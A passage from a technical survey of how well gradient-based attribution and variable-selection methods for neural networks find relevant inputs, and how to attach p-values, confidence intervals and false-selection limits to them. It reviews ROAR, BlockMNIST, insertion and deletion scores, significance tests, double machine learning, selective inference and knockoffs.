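What SelectPFN can detect depends on the synthetic datasets. Luo finds that the sample size needed to detect an input with signal strength $\kappa_j$ grows like

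$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa_j^2}\cdot\frac{2}{a_j}\log\frac{1}{\omega}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the share of synthetic datasets in which inputs act as this one does, and $a_j$ is an efficiency of at most 1. With $\kappa_j = 0.1\sigma$ and $a_j = 1$, about 920 observations are needed if $\omega$ is 1%, and about 2,800 if it is one in a million. Inputs that act only through interactions can have average slopes of zero. In simulations, adding datasets with inputs that act only this way raised the detection rate for such inputs from 6% to 36%, and a larger network raised it to 52%.

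Luo also proves that good average performance on synthetic data does not guarantee correct selection for any particular $f_0$. A separate procedure limits the expected share of selections that are false, however badly the network has learned. It compares each input with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that carries no additional information about the outcome. The analyst must know the joint distribution of the inputs to construct valid knockoffs.

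| Method | What it selects | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| SDORE | Inputs, after a cut-off on their slopes | Few relevant inputs, a known $d^*$ and a smooth $f_0$ |
| DeepIn | Inputs and combinations of inputs | Strong enough signals in every non-zero part of the model |
| TensorNN | The number of patterns | Patterns of low rank in the same position in every case |
| SelectPFN | Inputs, with probabilities | Synthetic datasets that resemble the real one, or a known input distribution for the limit on false selections |

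## Do attributions find the right inputs when the answer is known?

Researchers can check an input selector on simulated data because they decide which inputs matter. Saliency maps of photographs are harder to check because nobody knows the regression function $f_0$, and a map can look convincing just by tracing the edges in the image. Some researchers remove the highlighted pixels and measure how much the model's performance drops, while others build datasets in which they know which inputs matter.

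### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every ImageNet photograph. They replaced a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered photographs. In this test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a better ranking makes the new network lose more accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy fell much further, probably in part because the original network had never seen images with blanked pixels.

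They also ran the opposite test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels. A good ranking should give low accuracy in the first test and high accuracy in the second. The network's accuracy was 76.2% on unaltered photographs.

| Ranking | Highest 90% removed | Only highest 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Plain gradient | 67.8% | 66.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.5% | 70.6% |
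| SmoothGrad | 70.3% | Not reported |
| Squared gradient | 62.3% | Not reported |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 10.8% | 65.7% |

In the removal test, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking. For the plain gradient, the sign of the slopes may explain this. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed slope, so removing the highest 90% left the pixels with the steepest negative slopes. Keeping only the top tenth or only the bottom tenth of the ranking preserved more accuracy than keeping a random tenth, as we would expect if pixels with steep slopes of either sign carry slightly more information than pixels with slopes near zero. Squaring the slopes, which ranks pixels by steepness regardless of sign, made the gradient slightly better than random.

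Squared SmoothGrad squares the slope at each noisy copy of the image before averaging. If $g_j$ is the slope for pixel $j$ at a random noisy copy, the score is

$$E[g_j^2] = \mathrm{Var}(g_j) + \big(E[g_j]\big)^2.$$

This is a local version of the mean squared slope from the previous section. A related method, VarGrad, uses only the variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why squaring and averaging together work so much better than either alone.

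In the second column of the table, the tenth of pixels that squared SmoothGrad ranked highest supported hardly more accuracy than a random tenth. The method is therefore better at identifying useless pixels than at picking out the most useful ones. Its lowest-ranked pixels may form whole regions of background, whereas a random tenth is scattered over the object and still shows it at low resolution. Removing random patches instead of random pixels would be a more demanding baseline.

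### What a retrained network can still use

Suppose two inputs are exact copies and either one determines the label. A network that uses only the first has the gradient $(1, 0)$, which correctly identifies the input it uses. If a researcher removes that input and retrains, the new network uses the second and loses no accuracy, so a perfect map and a map that highlights noise score the same on this test. ImageNet photographs contain much of this redundancy. Even after Hooker and colleagues removed 99% of the pixels at random, a retrained network classified 45.4% of the photographs correctly.

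The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a map highlights exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3, blanking those pixels may leave a 3-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognize. Schwenke and Atzmueller discuss this problem and redundancy in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025).

ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data. This helps locate that information, but it doesn't show which pixels the original network used, because retraining replaces that network.

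### Steep pixels against flat ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the two ends of a ranking directly. They train one network on only the top fraction $k$ of the pixels in each image and another on only the bottom fraction $k$:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. In Hooker and colleagues' results, squared SmoothGrad would score about 55 percentage points at $k = 10\%$ and the signed gradient about −1.

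Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the slope. The score was positive for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, and close to zero at most values of $k$ for similar networks trained on pictures of clothing. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest slopes were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

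Adversarial training reversed this result. The gradients of adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the attacker's budget, which limits how much each training image can change. On house numbers with $k = 10\%$, these gradients scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the gradients of ordinary networks.

These experiments also involved retraining, so a negative score does not prove that the original network did not use the pixels with the largest gradients. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot be conclusive unless we know which features the network uses.

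### A digit and a decoy

They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern of lines in every image. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the decoy pattern changed almost none of their predictions. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the decoy, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

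Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients of ordinary networks also mark places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they put the digit at the top of every image and trained new networks. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and not the decoy. This control is convincing because the decoy was unchanged, although the main comparison relies on looking at the maps.

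They also prove a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the data it covers, the informative block can be in any of several positions, and the other positions never contain information. If the data has little noise, some classifier with the largest possible margin has equally large gradients at every position where the block can appear and zero gradient elsewhere. Gradient descent on such a network leads to a classifier with the largest margin if it converges, but the theorem does not cover deep networks or rule out other solutions with the same margin.

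Their simplest example has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, the rest are 0, and the label is the value of the non-zero input. Two functions that classify every case correctly are

$$f_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^5 x_j, \qquad f_{\text{gate}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^5 \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_j - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_j - 1)\big].$$

Both functions return exactly 1 or −1 on the data. When the second input is 1, the gradient of the sum is 1 for each of the first five inputs, while the gradient of the second function is 2 for the second input and 0 for all others. The data provide no basis for preferring either gradient, because they contain no cases in between.

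If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.35, the limit Shah and colleagues used in this example, the sum can fall by $5 \times 0.35 = 1.75$, from 1 to −0.75, which gives the wrong class. The second function can fall only to 0.3, because it is flat around zero and so small changes in the four empty positions don't affect it. Adversarial training therefore rules out the sum. In the experiment, the adversarially trained network's gradient did highlight only the informative input, while the ordinary network's gradient gave all five positions equal weight.

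Whether leakage is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. If the network computes the sum, raising an empty input would raise the output, so the gradient correctly shows where a change would have an effect. But it will mislead a reader who wants to know which part of this image led to the prediction. For the sum, gradient times input would correctly give the empty inputs a score of zero, because their values are zero. The decoy in BlockMNIST has bright lines, so it would not automatically get a score of zero.

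### Logical rules

Schwenke and Atzmueller build the label from AND, OR and XOR gates, so they know which inputs each case requires. They also add inputs that never affect the label. A relevant input should score higher than all the irrelevant ones.

Two gates show why this is difficult. Code true as 1 and false as 0, suppose both inputs are true, and extend each rule smoothly between these values:

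| Rule | Formula | Gradient at (1, 1) | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| XOR | $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

For OR, changing either input alone has no effect, so both slopes are zero. For XOR, the output is the same at both ends of the path, so the Integrated Gradients scores add up to zero, and by symmetry each is zero. Both methods are computed correctly, but each gives the relevant inputs a score of zero for one of the rules.

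The experiments covered 21 datasets and 14 attribution methods, on convolutional networks and small transformers. The plain gradient was not among the methods. The main results include only networks that had learned the rule perfectly, which about three quarters of them did. Schwenke and Atzmueller counted a failure whenever a needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Averaged over the two classes, the failure rates of four methods were:

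| Method | Cases with a failure |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Attention weights | 48% |
| GradCAM++ | 50% |

Integrated Gradients had the lowest failure rate of the 14 methods but still failed in about a quarter of cases. It did best when the signs of its scores were ignored, as the gradient did in ROAR. These rates favor the methods in one respect, because the researchers chose the treatment of negative scores that worked best for each method on this measure.

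In another respect the test is strict, because a single irrelevant input with a high score is enough for a failure. But a network can label every case correctly while its raw output still responds to that input, so the score may accurately reflect the network even though the input plays no part in the rule that generated the data.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also used these datasets to measure how much the pattern of masked inputs reveals. They hid every input that did not score above the irrelevant ones and retrained the networks. The retrained networks were more accurate than the visible inputs could justify, even after allowing for informed guessing. The average excess was between 4 and 21 percentage points, depending on the attribution method. This supports the objection that retrained networks can get information from the mask itself, though the size of the effect may differ for photographs.

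The transformers in this study had only two layers and worked on short sequences of logical inputs. Their failure rates may not carry over to large language models, which process thousands of words and may follow rules nobody has written down.

### Insertion and deletion scores

A researcher who wants to judge a map of one particular network can alter the image without retraining. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, describe the usual procedure:

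1. For the insertion curve, start with a blurred image and restore its pixels in order of importance, recording the probability of the originally predicted class after each step. A good ranking raises the probability quickly, so the area under the curve is large.
2. For the deletion curve, start with the full image and replace its pixels with zeros in the same order. A good ranking lowers the probability quickly, so the area is small.
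3. Subtract the second area from the first.

Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, including a vision transformer, the plain gradient scored 0.294 on average and Integrated Gradients scored 0.374. RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records the effect, scored 0.422. The paper's own method, Ra-NEM, scored highest, at 0.494.

Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce maps with high insertion and deletion scores. Its success on these scores is evidence that the training worked, but not that its maps are correct. Even with this advantage, it ranked only fifth on one of the four networks.

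The choice of replacement also affects the scores. On a ConvNeXt network, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, while RISE scored 0.267 and 0.198. The three methods compared stayed in the same order, but changing the replacement value can reverse a ranking for linear models, as described earlier. If the network is not retrained, a low score may partly reflect how it reacts to unnatural images.

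A single ranking may not even be able to describe the network. Suppose three inputs all equal 1, blanked inputs become 0 and the output is

$$\hat f(x) = \max(0.6\,x_3,\; x_1x_2).$$

The most useful single input is $x_3$, which gives 0.6, but the most useful pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives 1. A ranking that starts with $x_3$ gets the best insertion score, even though removing $x_3$ from the full input changes nothing. Møller and colleagues show that the best ranking also gives the best subset of every size if each best subset contains the smaller best subsets. They accept that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models.

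### Robust networks and their decision boundaries

Adversarially trained networks are often called robust because small attacks do not change their predictions. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain these networks' clearer attribution maps by the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient points straight across the boundary. A ReLU network has a different slope in each linear region, so its gradient at $x$ may point towards the extension of a boundary that does not exist there.

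If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around $x$, the gradient at $x$ differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to that point. Robust networks tend to have smaller $\lambda$. On ImageNet, the average difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.41 for one trained against an attacker who could move each image by a total distance of 3. Part of this drop may be due to smaller gradients in the robust network.

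Wang and colleagues also compared the maps with boxes that people had drawn around the objects in 1,500 photographs. One measure was the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores. Another was the share of the scores that fell inside the box:

| Method | Overlap, ordinary network | Overlap, robust network | Share inside, ordinary network | Share inside, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
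| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Robust training concentrated the scores on the objects but barely changed the overlap. For the plain gradient, half of the pixels inside the box had positive slopes in each network, as we would expect if the signs were random.

The boxes are also an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues found many that missed relevant objects or were too large. A network may also rely on the background, in which case an accurate map should highlight pixels outside the box.

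### Why robust training makes gradients sparse

Maps of robust networks often contain only a few bright pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a theorem about this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. They minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(X_i), Y_i\big) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) + \lambda R.$$

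The first term is the ordinary loss and $R$ is weight decay. The middle term, a form of total variation, measures how far an attacker can push the output in the wrong direction by changing every input by up to $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ the network is nearly linear within the attacker's reach. The worst attack moves each input in the direction of its slope or against it, which changes the output by about

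$$\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^d \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right|.$$

The attack budget therefore acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes. Among gradients of the same length, this sum is smallest when only one slope is non-zero. For example, $(1, 0)$ has a sum of 1, while $(0.71, 0.71)$ has about the same length and a sum of 1.42.

In the theorem, the sample and the network grow while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero at matching rates, such as $n^{-1/3}$. The fitted networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a function with the lowest possible expected loss. If several functions share that lowest loss, the limit minimises

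$$E\,\|\nabla f(X)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights of a wide network must be to produce $f$.

Lunk and colleagues note that their proof requires weight decay and the attack penalty to be of comparable strength, and that it does not cover deep networks. They expect it to extend to more than two classes but do not prove this. Their objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular losses, although the two methods gave similar results in their experiments. They leave SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to future work.

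The loss determines how much the penalty can affect the learned function in the limit. Under the theorem's assumptions, only one function minimizes cross-entropy, because the loss is strictly convex and the inputs have positive density everywhere. The penalty therefore cannot change the limit, and any sparsity has to come from an attack budget that has not yet shrunk to zero. With absolute error, the best output is 1 where class 1 is more likely and 0 where class 0 is more likely, so the penalty can affect the function only where both classes are exactly equally likely. There $f_0$ is constant at one half, so its slope is zero in every direction, while the network's sparse gradient may be nonzero.

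In experiments with real attack budgets, adversarial training made gradients sparser. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per budget and examined existing ResNet50s for ImageNet. Larger budgets reduced the average sum of absolute slopes and increased the share of slopes below a fixed threshold. A sparsity measure that ignores the gradient's overall size also increased, so the results can't be explained by all slopes shrinking equally.

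### Is a cleaner map more accurate?

Lunk and colleagues found no increase in the size-independent measure of sparsity when the attacker's budget limited the total distance moved instead of the change to each pixel. Shah and colleagues used an attacker with this total-distance limit for their main BlockMNIST networks, and the gradients still did not highlight the decoy. A gradient can therefore highlight the right block even if adversarial training has not made it sparser by this measure.

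A sparse map can also omit inputs that matter. The attack penalty, like the absolute-value penalty in the previous section, can remove a small but real slope, so a dark pixel on a robust network's map does not prove that the input is irrelevant.

The BlockMNIST result is the best evidence that robust training can make attributions more accurate as well as better looking, because the decoy carries no information about the class. But the result applies only to the robust network, so an engineer debugging an ordinary network cannot substitute the robust network's map.

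## How can a gradient attribution be given a p-value or a confidence interval?

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the estimand in 95% of repetitions. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis, such as "this input is irrelevant", were true. Both depend on what changes between repetitions, so the analyst has to decide whether to repeat the method's random draws, the training run or the data collection. The exception is the slope of one trained network, which needs neither a confidence interval nor a p-value because backpropagation computes it exactly.

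### What seeds, resamples and random draws leave out

| What the analyst repeats | What the interval describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad's noisy copies | The blurred slope of this network | Training noise, finite data and bias |
| Training with new seeds on the same data | The average slope over networks trained on these data | Finite data and bias |
| Training on resampled data | The average slope over networks and datasets | Bias |

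None of these intervals accounts for bias, so more repetitions can make them less likely to contain the slope of the regression function $f_0$. Suppose the slopes of retrained networks have a standard deviation of 0.3 and an average that is 0.2 below the slope of $f_0$. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the networks' average slope contains the slope of $f_0$ about 44% of the time with ten networks and almost never with 100.

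Classical estimators have the same difficulty at a single input. In the earlier example with two noisy measurements, the best step was 0.53, where the largest possible bias and the standard deviation were both 0.27. The usual interval of ±1.96 standard deviations covers the true slope only 83% of the time in the worst case. Widening it to ±2.65 standard deviations restores 95% coverage, but calculating 2.65 requires knowing a limit on the curvature of $f_0$. Most methods with a guarantee about $f_0$ therefore concern a summary of its slopes over the whole population.

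### A test based on the mean squared slope

In *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, Horel and Giesecke test the null hypothesis that the mean squared slope of $f_0$ in one input is zero. They consider regression with independent observations and a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1. The test has four steps:

1. Fit the network to the $n$ observations. The number of hidden units may grow with $n$, but the weights must stay within fixed limits.
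2. Average the network's squared slope in input $j$ over the training inputs, and call the result $\hat\lambda_j$.
3. Work out the distribution of $\hat\lambda_j$ for an irrelevant input.
4. Call the input significant at the 5% level if $\hat\lambda_j$ exceeds the 95% quantile of that distribution.

The third step is the hard one. For an irrelevant input, $\hat\lambda_j$ consists entirely of squared errors, so it is never negative and does not follow a bell curve around zero. Its distribution involves chi-squared variables, which are squares of standard normal variables. As $n$ grows,

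$$r_n^2\,\hat\lambda_j \;\to\; B^2\,\frac{\sum_i (\alpha_{ij}^2/c_i^4)\,\chi_i^2}{\sum_i \chi_i^2/c_i^2}, \qquad r_n = \left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right)^{\frac{d+1}{2(2d+1)}}.$$

The sums run over waves of different frequencies, each with its own chi-squared variable $\chi_i^2$. Taking the slope in input $j$ multiplies wave $i$ by $\alpha_{ij}$, and $c_i$ grows with the frequency, so high-frequency waves contribute little. The constant $B$ limits the size of $f_0$ and its derivatives. Horel and Giesecke call this distribution a mixture of chi-squared distributions, but it is a ratio of two weighted sums, because the denominator is also random. With eight inputs and 100,000 observations, $r_n^2$ is about 122.

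The theorem assumes that the fitted network nearly maximises a version of the training objective without the average penalty for deviating from $f_0$. Ordinary training includes that penalty, so it is unclear when the assumption holds. The formula also doesn't contain the noise level, although noisier outcomes should produce larger slopes with respect to an irrelevant input.

One way to get critical values from this formula is to cut off the sums after a limited number of waves and draw the chi-squared variables 10,000 times. The constant $B$ is unknown, so Horel and Giesecke calibrate the distribution by adding several inputs of pure noise, refitting the network, and scaling the distribution to match the largest $\hat\lambda_j$ among the noise inputs.

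The other way uses 500 networks with random weights. The analyst gives each network a random normal score whose variance is the network's mean squared output, picks the network with the highest score and records its mean squared slope. Repeating this 10,000 times gives an approximate distribution.

They tested both versions on data from

$$Y = 8 + X_1^2 + X_2X_3 + \cos X_4 + e^{X_5X_6} + 0.1X_7 + \text{noise},$$

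with an eighth, irrelevant input, all inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 100,000 training observations. The estimates were accurate: 1.31 for $X_1$, where the true value is 1.33, and 0.0101 for $X_7$, where it is 0.01. The irrelevant input scored 0.000004. Across 250 datasets, both versions detected all seven relevant inputs every time.

The false positives are less reassuring. A test at the 5% level should reject the irrelevant input in about 5% of datasets. The version with waves rejected it in 35% of them, and the version with random networks rejected it in none. Horel and Giesecke describe the second result as perfect, but a rate of zero suggests that the critical value is too high, which would make weak inputs harder to detect. The simulation could not show this problem because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01 and even the weakest relevant input had a much larger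 effect.

They also applied the second version to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 inputs. The previous sale price had the largest mean squared slope, followed by the land area and the month of sale. All but four inputs were significant. The sales took place between 1970 and 2017 and may include the same house more than once, so the assumption of independent observations is doubtful. Several inputs are also different measures of a property's taxable value, so it may be hard to tell from the data how to divide the slope among them.

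*A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (2022) tests the same null hypothesis, also with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Its statistic has an ordinary chi-squared limit, which is simpler to use.

### Intervals from a Bayesian network

A Bayesian neural network is a probability distribution over networks. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights, and the data shift probability towards weights that fit well. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Liu, 2019) uses this distribution to construct an interval for each input's mean squared slope. The analyst draws many networks from the distribution, computes the input's mean squared slope in each, subtracts an estimate of the part due to noise, and takes a range that contains 95% of the results. An input counts as relevant if its range excludes zero.

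Such a range is called a credible interval, and it need not contain the truth in 95% of repeated datasets. Liu's main theorem is that it does so for large $n$, because the distribution of the mean squared slope approaches a bell curve with the right width. The theorem has several conditions:

- $f_0$ is itself a network of the assumed kind, or close enough to one.
- The noise is normal with a known standard deviation.
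- The number of inputs stays fixed as $n$ grows.
- The number of units per layer grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

The analyst also has to draw from the distribution accurately, which Liu acknowledges can be infeasible for large datasets.

The theorem is least helpful for an irrelevant input. The variance of the limiting bell curve is proportional to the squared size of a function computed from the slope of $f_0$ in that input. If the slope is zero everywhere, the variance is also zero and the bell curve collapses to a point, so the theorem does not give the probability that an interval wrongly excludes zero. This happens because the slope is squared, and near zero a small error in the slope has almost no first-order effect on its square. Horel and Giesecke needed a second-order calculation for the same reason.

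Liu also states that the mean squared slopes converge at least as fast as the predictions. Accurate predictions alone cannot guarantee this, because a ReLU network can contain the fine zigzags described earlier. The result therefore requires the Bayesian network to assign little probability to functions with such zigzags.

In simulations with five relevant inputs out of 200, Liu measured selection with the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds all the relevant inputs and nothing else. With 500 observations, the intervals scored 0.92 and a permutation test with random forests scored 0.70. This is good evidence that the method selects inputs well, although the true function was a small neural network, which favours methods based on networks.

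### Testing lost accuracy instead of slopes

A more recent method avoids input gradients. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, define an input's importance as the drop in the best achievable predictive performance when that input is excluded. Unlike the mean squared slope, this quantity does not depend on the input's units, and it can detect a relevant input even if the slope is nonzero only in gaps in the data.

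Estimating this loss directly would require retraining the network without each input in turn. Lazy training avoids the retraining by treating the network as linear in small changes to its trained weights, so the analyst only has to fit a penalised logistic regression. The gradients in this calculation are with respect to the weights, not the inputs, so they are not attributions.

Most earlier tests were for regression, whereas Singh and colleagues cover binary outcomes and deep ReLU networks. They also report a smaller approximation error than an earlier lazy-training method, whose error was of order $1/\sqrt n$, as large as the random variation that a confidence interval is supposed to measure. The new error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Their theory still needs assumptions about the size of the network, the penalty and the kernel formed from the weight gradients.

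Measuring an input's importance by the accuracy lost without it has the same problem as using a squared slope when the true importance is zero. If the input is irrelevant, the best models with and without it are identical, so the leading random terms in their estimated performance cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Evaluating the two models on separate halves of the data prevents this but makes the estimate noisier.

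### Correcting an average slope

The plain average of the slopes has no squaring, so an ordinary bell-curve interval can work. Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning*, estimate

$$\theta = E\left[\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x}(X, Z)\right],$$

where $X$ is the input of interest and $Z$ contains all the others. Under further assumptions, including that the analyst has measured the relevant confounders in $Z$, $\theta$ is the average effect of a tiny increase in everyone's $X$, per unit of increase.

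The obvious estimate is the average slope of a fitted model, but flexible models usually need some regularisation, which biases the slopes. Suppose $X$ is standard normal, $f_0(x) = x$ and the training penalty shrinks the fit to $\hat f(x) = 0.9x$. The average slope is then 0.9 instead of 1, and averaging over more inputs does not change it.

The outcomes contain the missing information, because the residuals $Y - \hat f(X)$ still rise with $X$. To use it, the analyst needs the slope in $X$ of the inputs' log density, with $Z$ held fixed, as in the earlier formula for an average slope. Statisticians call this slope the score, $\ell(x,z)$.

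The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{\partial\hat f}{\partial x}(X_i,Z_i) - \hat\ell(X_i,Z_i)\big(Y_i - \hat f(X_i,Z_i)\big)\right].$$

In the example, the score is $-x$, so the correction averages $X(Y - 0.9X)$. This has a mean of 0.1, which brings the estimate to 1.

The score is also unknown in practice, but errors in it matter less than one might expect. By integration by parts, the remaining bias is

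$$E\big[(\ell - \hat\ell)(f_0 - \hat f)\big].$$

If the analyst estimates the score as $-0.8x$ in the example, the correction is 0.08 and the total is 0.98. The bias of 0.02 is the product of a 10% error in the fit and a 20% error in the score. It vanishes if either the fit or the score is right, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. If both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the bias shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ and becomes negligible next to the random error.

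The residuals must come from observations that were not used to fit the model. If a network fits every training outcome exactly, its residuals on the training data are all zero, and so is the correction. Klyne and Shah therefore split the data into five parts, fit the model and the score on four, apply the formula to the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

The fitted model's slopes also have to be reasonable. The sine wave from the first section barely affects the average slope over the population, but its slopes have a standard deviation of 71. Their average over 10,000 sampled inputs has a standard error of 0.7, so the interval would be valid but too wide to be useful. Decision trees have the opposite problem, because their slopes are zero almost everywhere.

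Klyne and Shah solve both problems by smoothing the fitted function $\tilde f$ in the direction of $X$ only:

$$\hat f(x,z) = E\big[\tilde f(x + hW, z)\big],$$

with $W$ standard normal. As with SmoothGrad, the analyst can compute the smoothed slope from the outputs of $\tilde f$ alone. Because only one variable needs smoothing, a grid of 101 points replaces the random draws. Suppose that the mean squared prediction error of $\tilde f$ shrinks like $n^{-a}$. If $h$ shrinks like $n^{-g}$ with $g$ at least $a/4$ but below $a/2$, the smoothed predictions keep this rate and the slope error tends to zero. The result requires limits on the curvature of $f_0$ and of the log density, but not on $\tilde f$, so it can cover ReLU networks as well as trees. To choose $h$ in practice, Klyne and Shah take the largest value that does not clearly worsen predictions on held-out data.

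They simplify the score in a similar way, by assuming that $Z$ affects only the mean and spread of $X$, which two ordinary regressions can estimate. The analyst then has to estimate a density slope for only one variable, the standardised residual.

In 18 simulated settings with boosted trees, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average slope at least 87% of the time, and close to 95% of the time in most settings. Three of the settings used real inputs from a pension dataset, where the assumption about $Z$ may not hold. An input can matter even if its interval includes zero, because positive and negative slopes can cancel in the average. The method still requires the density of $X$ to fall to zero at any edge of its range.

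### Testing a region selected by the same image

Saliency maps create a different problem because the analyst usually looks at the map before deciding what to test. Suppose a pixel contains only standard normal noise, and the analyst tests it only if its value exceeds 2. For a value of 2.3, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.011. But about 47% of noise values above 2 also exceed 2.3, so the correct p-value is 0.47.

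Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, apply this correction, called selective inference, to regions that a trained network highlights. They treat an image as an unknown signal plus normal noise with a known variance, and compare it with a reference image, such as a scan of a healthy brain. The network stays fixed. Their procedure has four steps:

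1. Compute the saliency map and select all pixels above a threshold.
2. Calculate the difference between the average brightness of this region in the image and in the reference.
3. Vary that difference while keeping everything else about the two images fixed, and record for which values the network would still highlight exactly the same region.
4. Calculate how often noise would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, counting only those values.

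The third step is feasible because many networks are piecewise linear. As the difference changes, each pixel's score follows a sequence of straight line segments, so a computer can find all the points where a score crosses the threshold.

In one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value for the highlighted region was 0.00 after rounding, while the selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. On simulated pairs of pure-noise images, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, while the selective test produced them at the correct rate.

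A small selective p-value shows that the brightness of the region differs from the reference, but not that the network relied on the region or that any slope is non-zero. Two healthy brains also differ in shape, so even a correct rejection need not indicate a tumour. Miwa and colleagues used class activation maps, which combine a network's last feature maps, in all their experiments, but they say the method also works with other maps. A ReLU network's gradient is constant on each facet, so the third step should be possible for gradient maps too.

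### Testing thousands of pixels

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If none of them matters and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, about

$$0.05 \times 50{,}176 \approx 2{,}509$$

will be significant anyway. This expected number is the same whether or not the tests are independent. But if neighbouring pixels have similar errors, the false positives will form clumps, which a reader could easily mistake for parts of an object. If 1,000 pixels do matter and the tests find them all, 71% of the significant pixels will still be false positives.

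The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pixel is then significant only if its p-value is below 0.000001, which means an estimate at least about 4.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the probability of any false positive below 5%, but makes weak effects very hard to detect. The correction is unusable for regions, as Miwa and colleagues point out, because an image of $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions. With 256 pixels, the p-value would have to be below $10^{-78}$.

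The knockoffs mentioned earlier set a less strict goal, which is to limit the expected share of selections that are false. The analyst constructs the artificial copy $\tilde x_j$ of each input $x_j$ without looking at the outcomes. Swapping any input with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and copies unchanged. The analyst then trains one model on the inputs and the copies together and computes

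$$W_j = \text{importance}(x_j) - \text{importance}(\tilde x_j),$$

where the importance could be the mean squared slope. If an input is irrelevant, it and its copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a target share $q$, the analyst selects all inputs with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t > 0$ for which

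$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

With 40 values above $t$ and three below $-t$, the ratio is 10%.

The guarantee holds for any sample size, and an inaccurate model only reduces the number of relevant inputs found. In Liu's simulations with 200 inputs and 500 observations, knockoffs scored 0.87 with a lasso and 0.44 with a random forest, and the random forest's results varied more.

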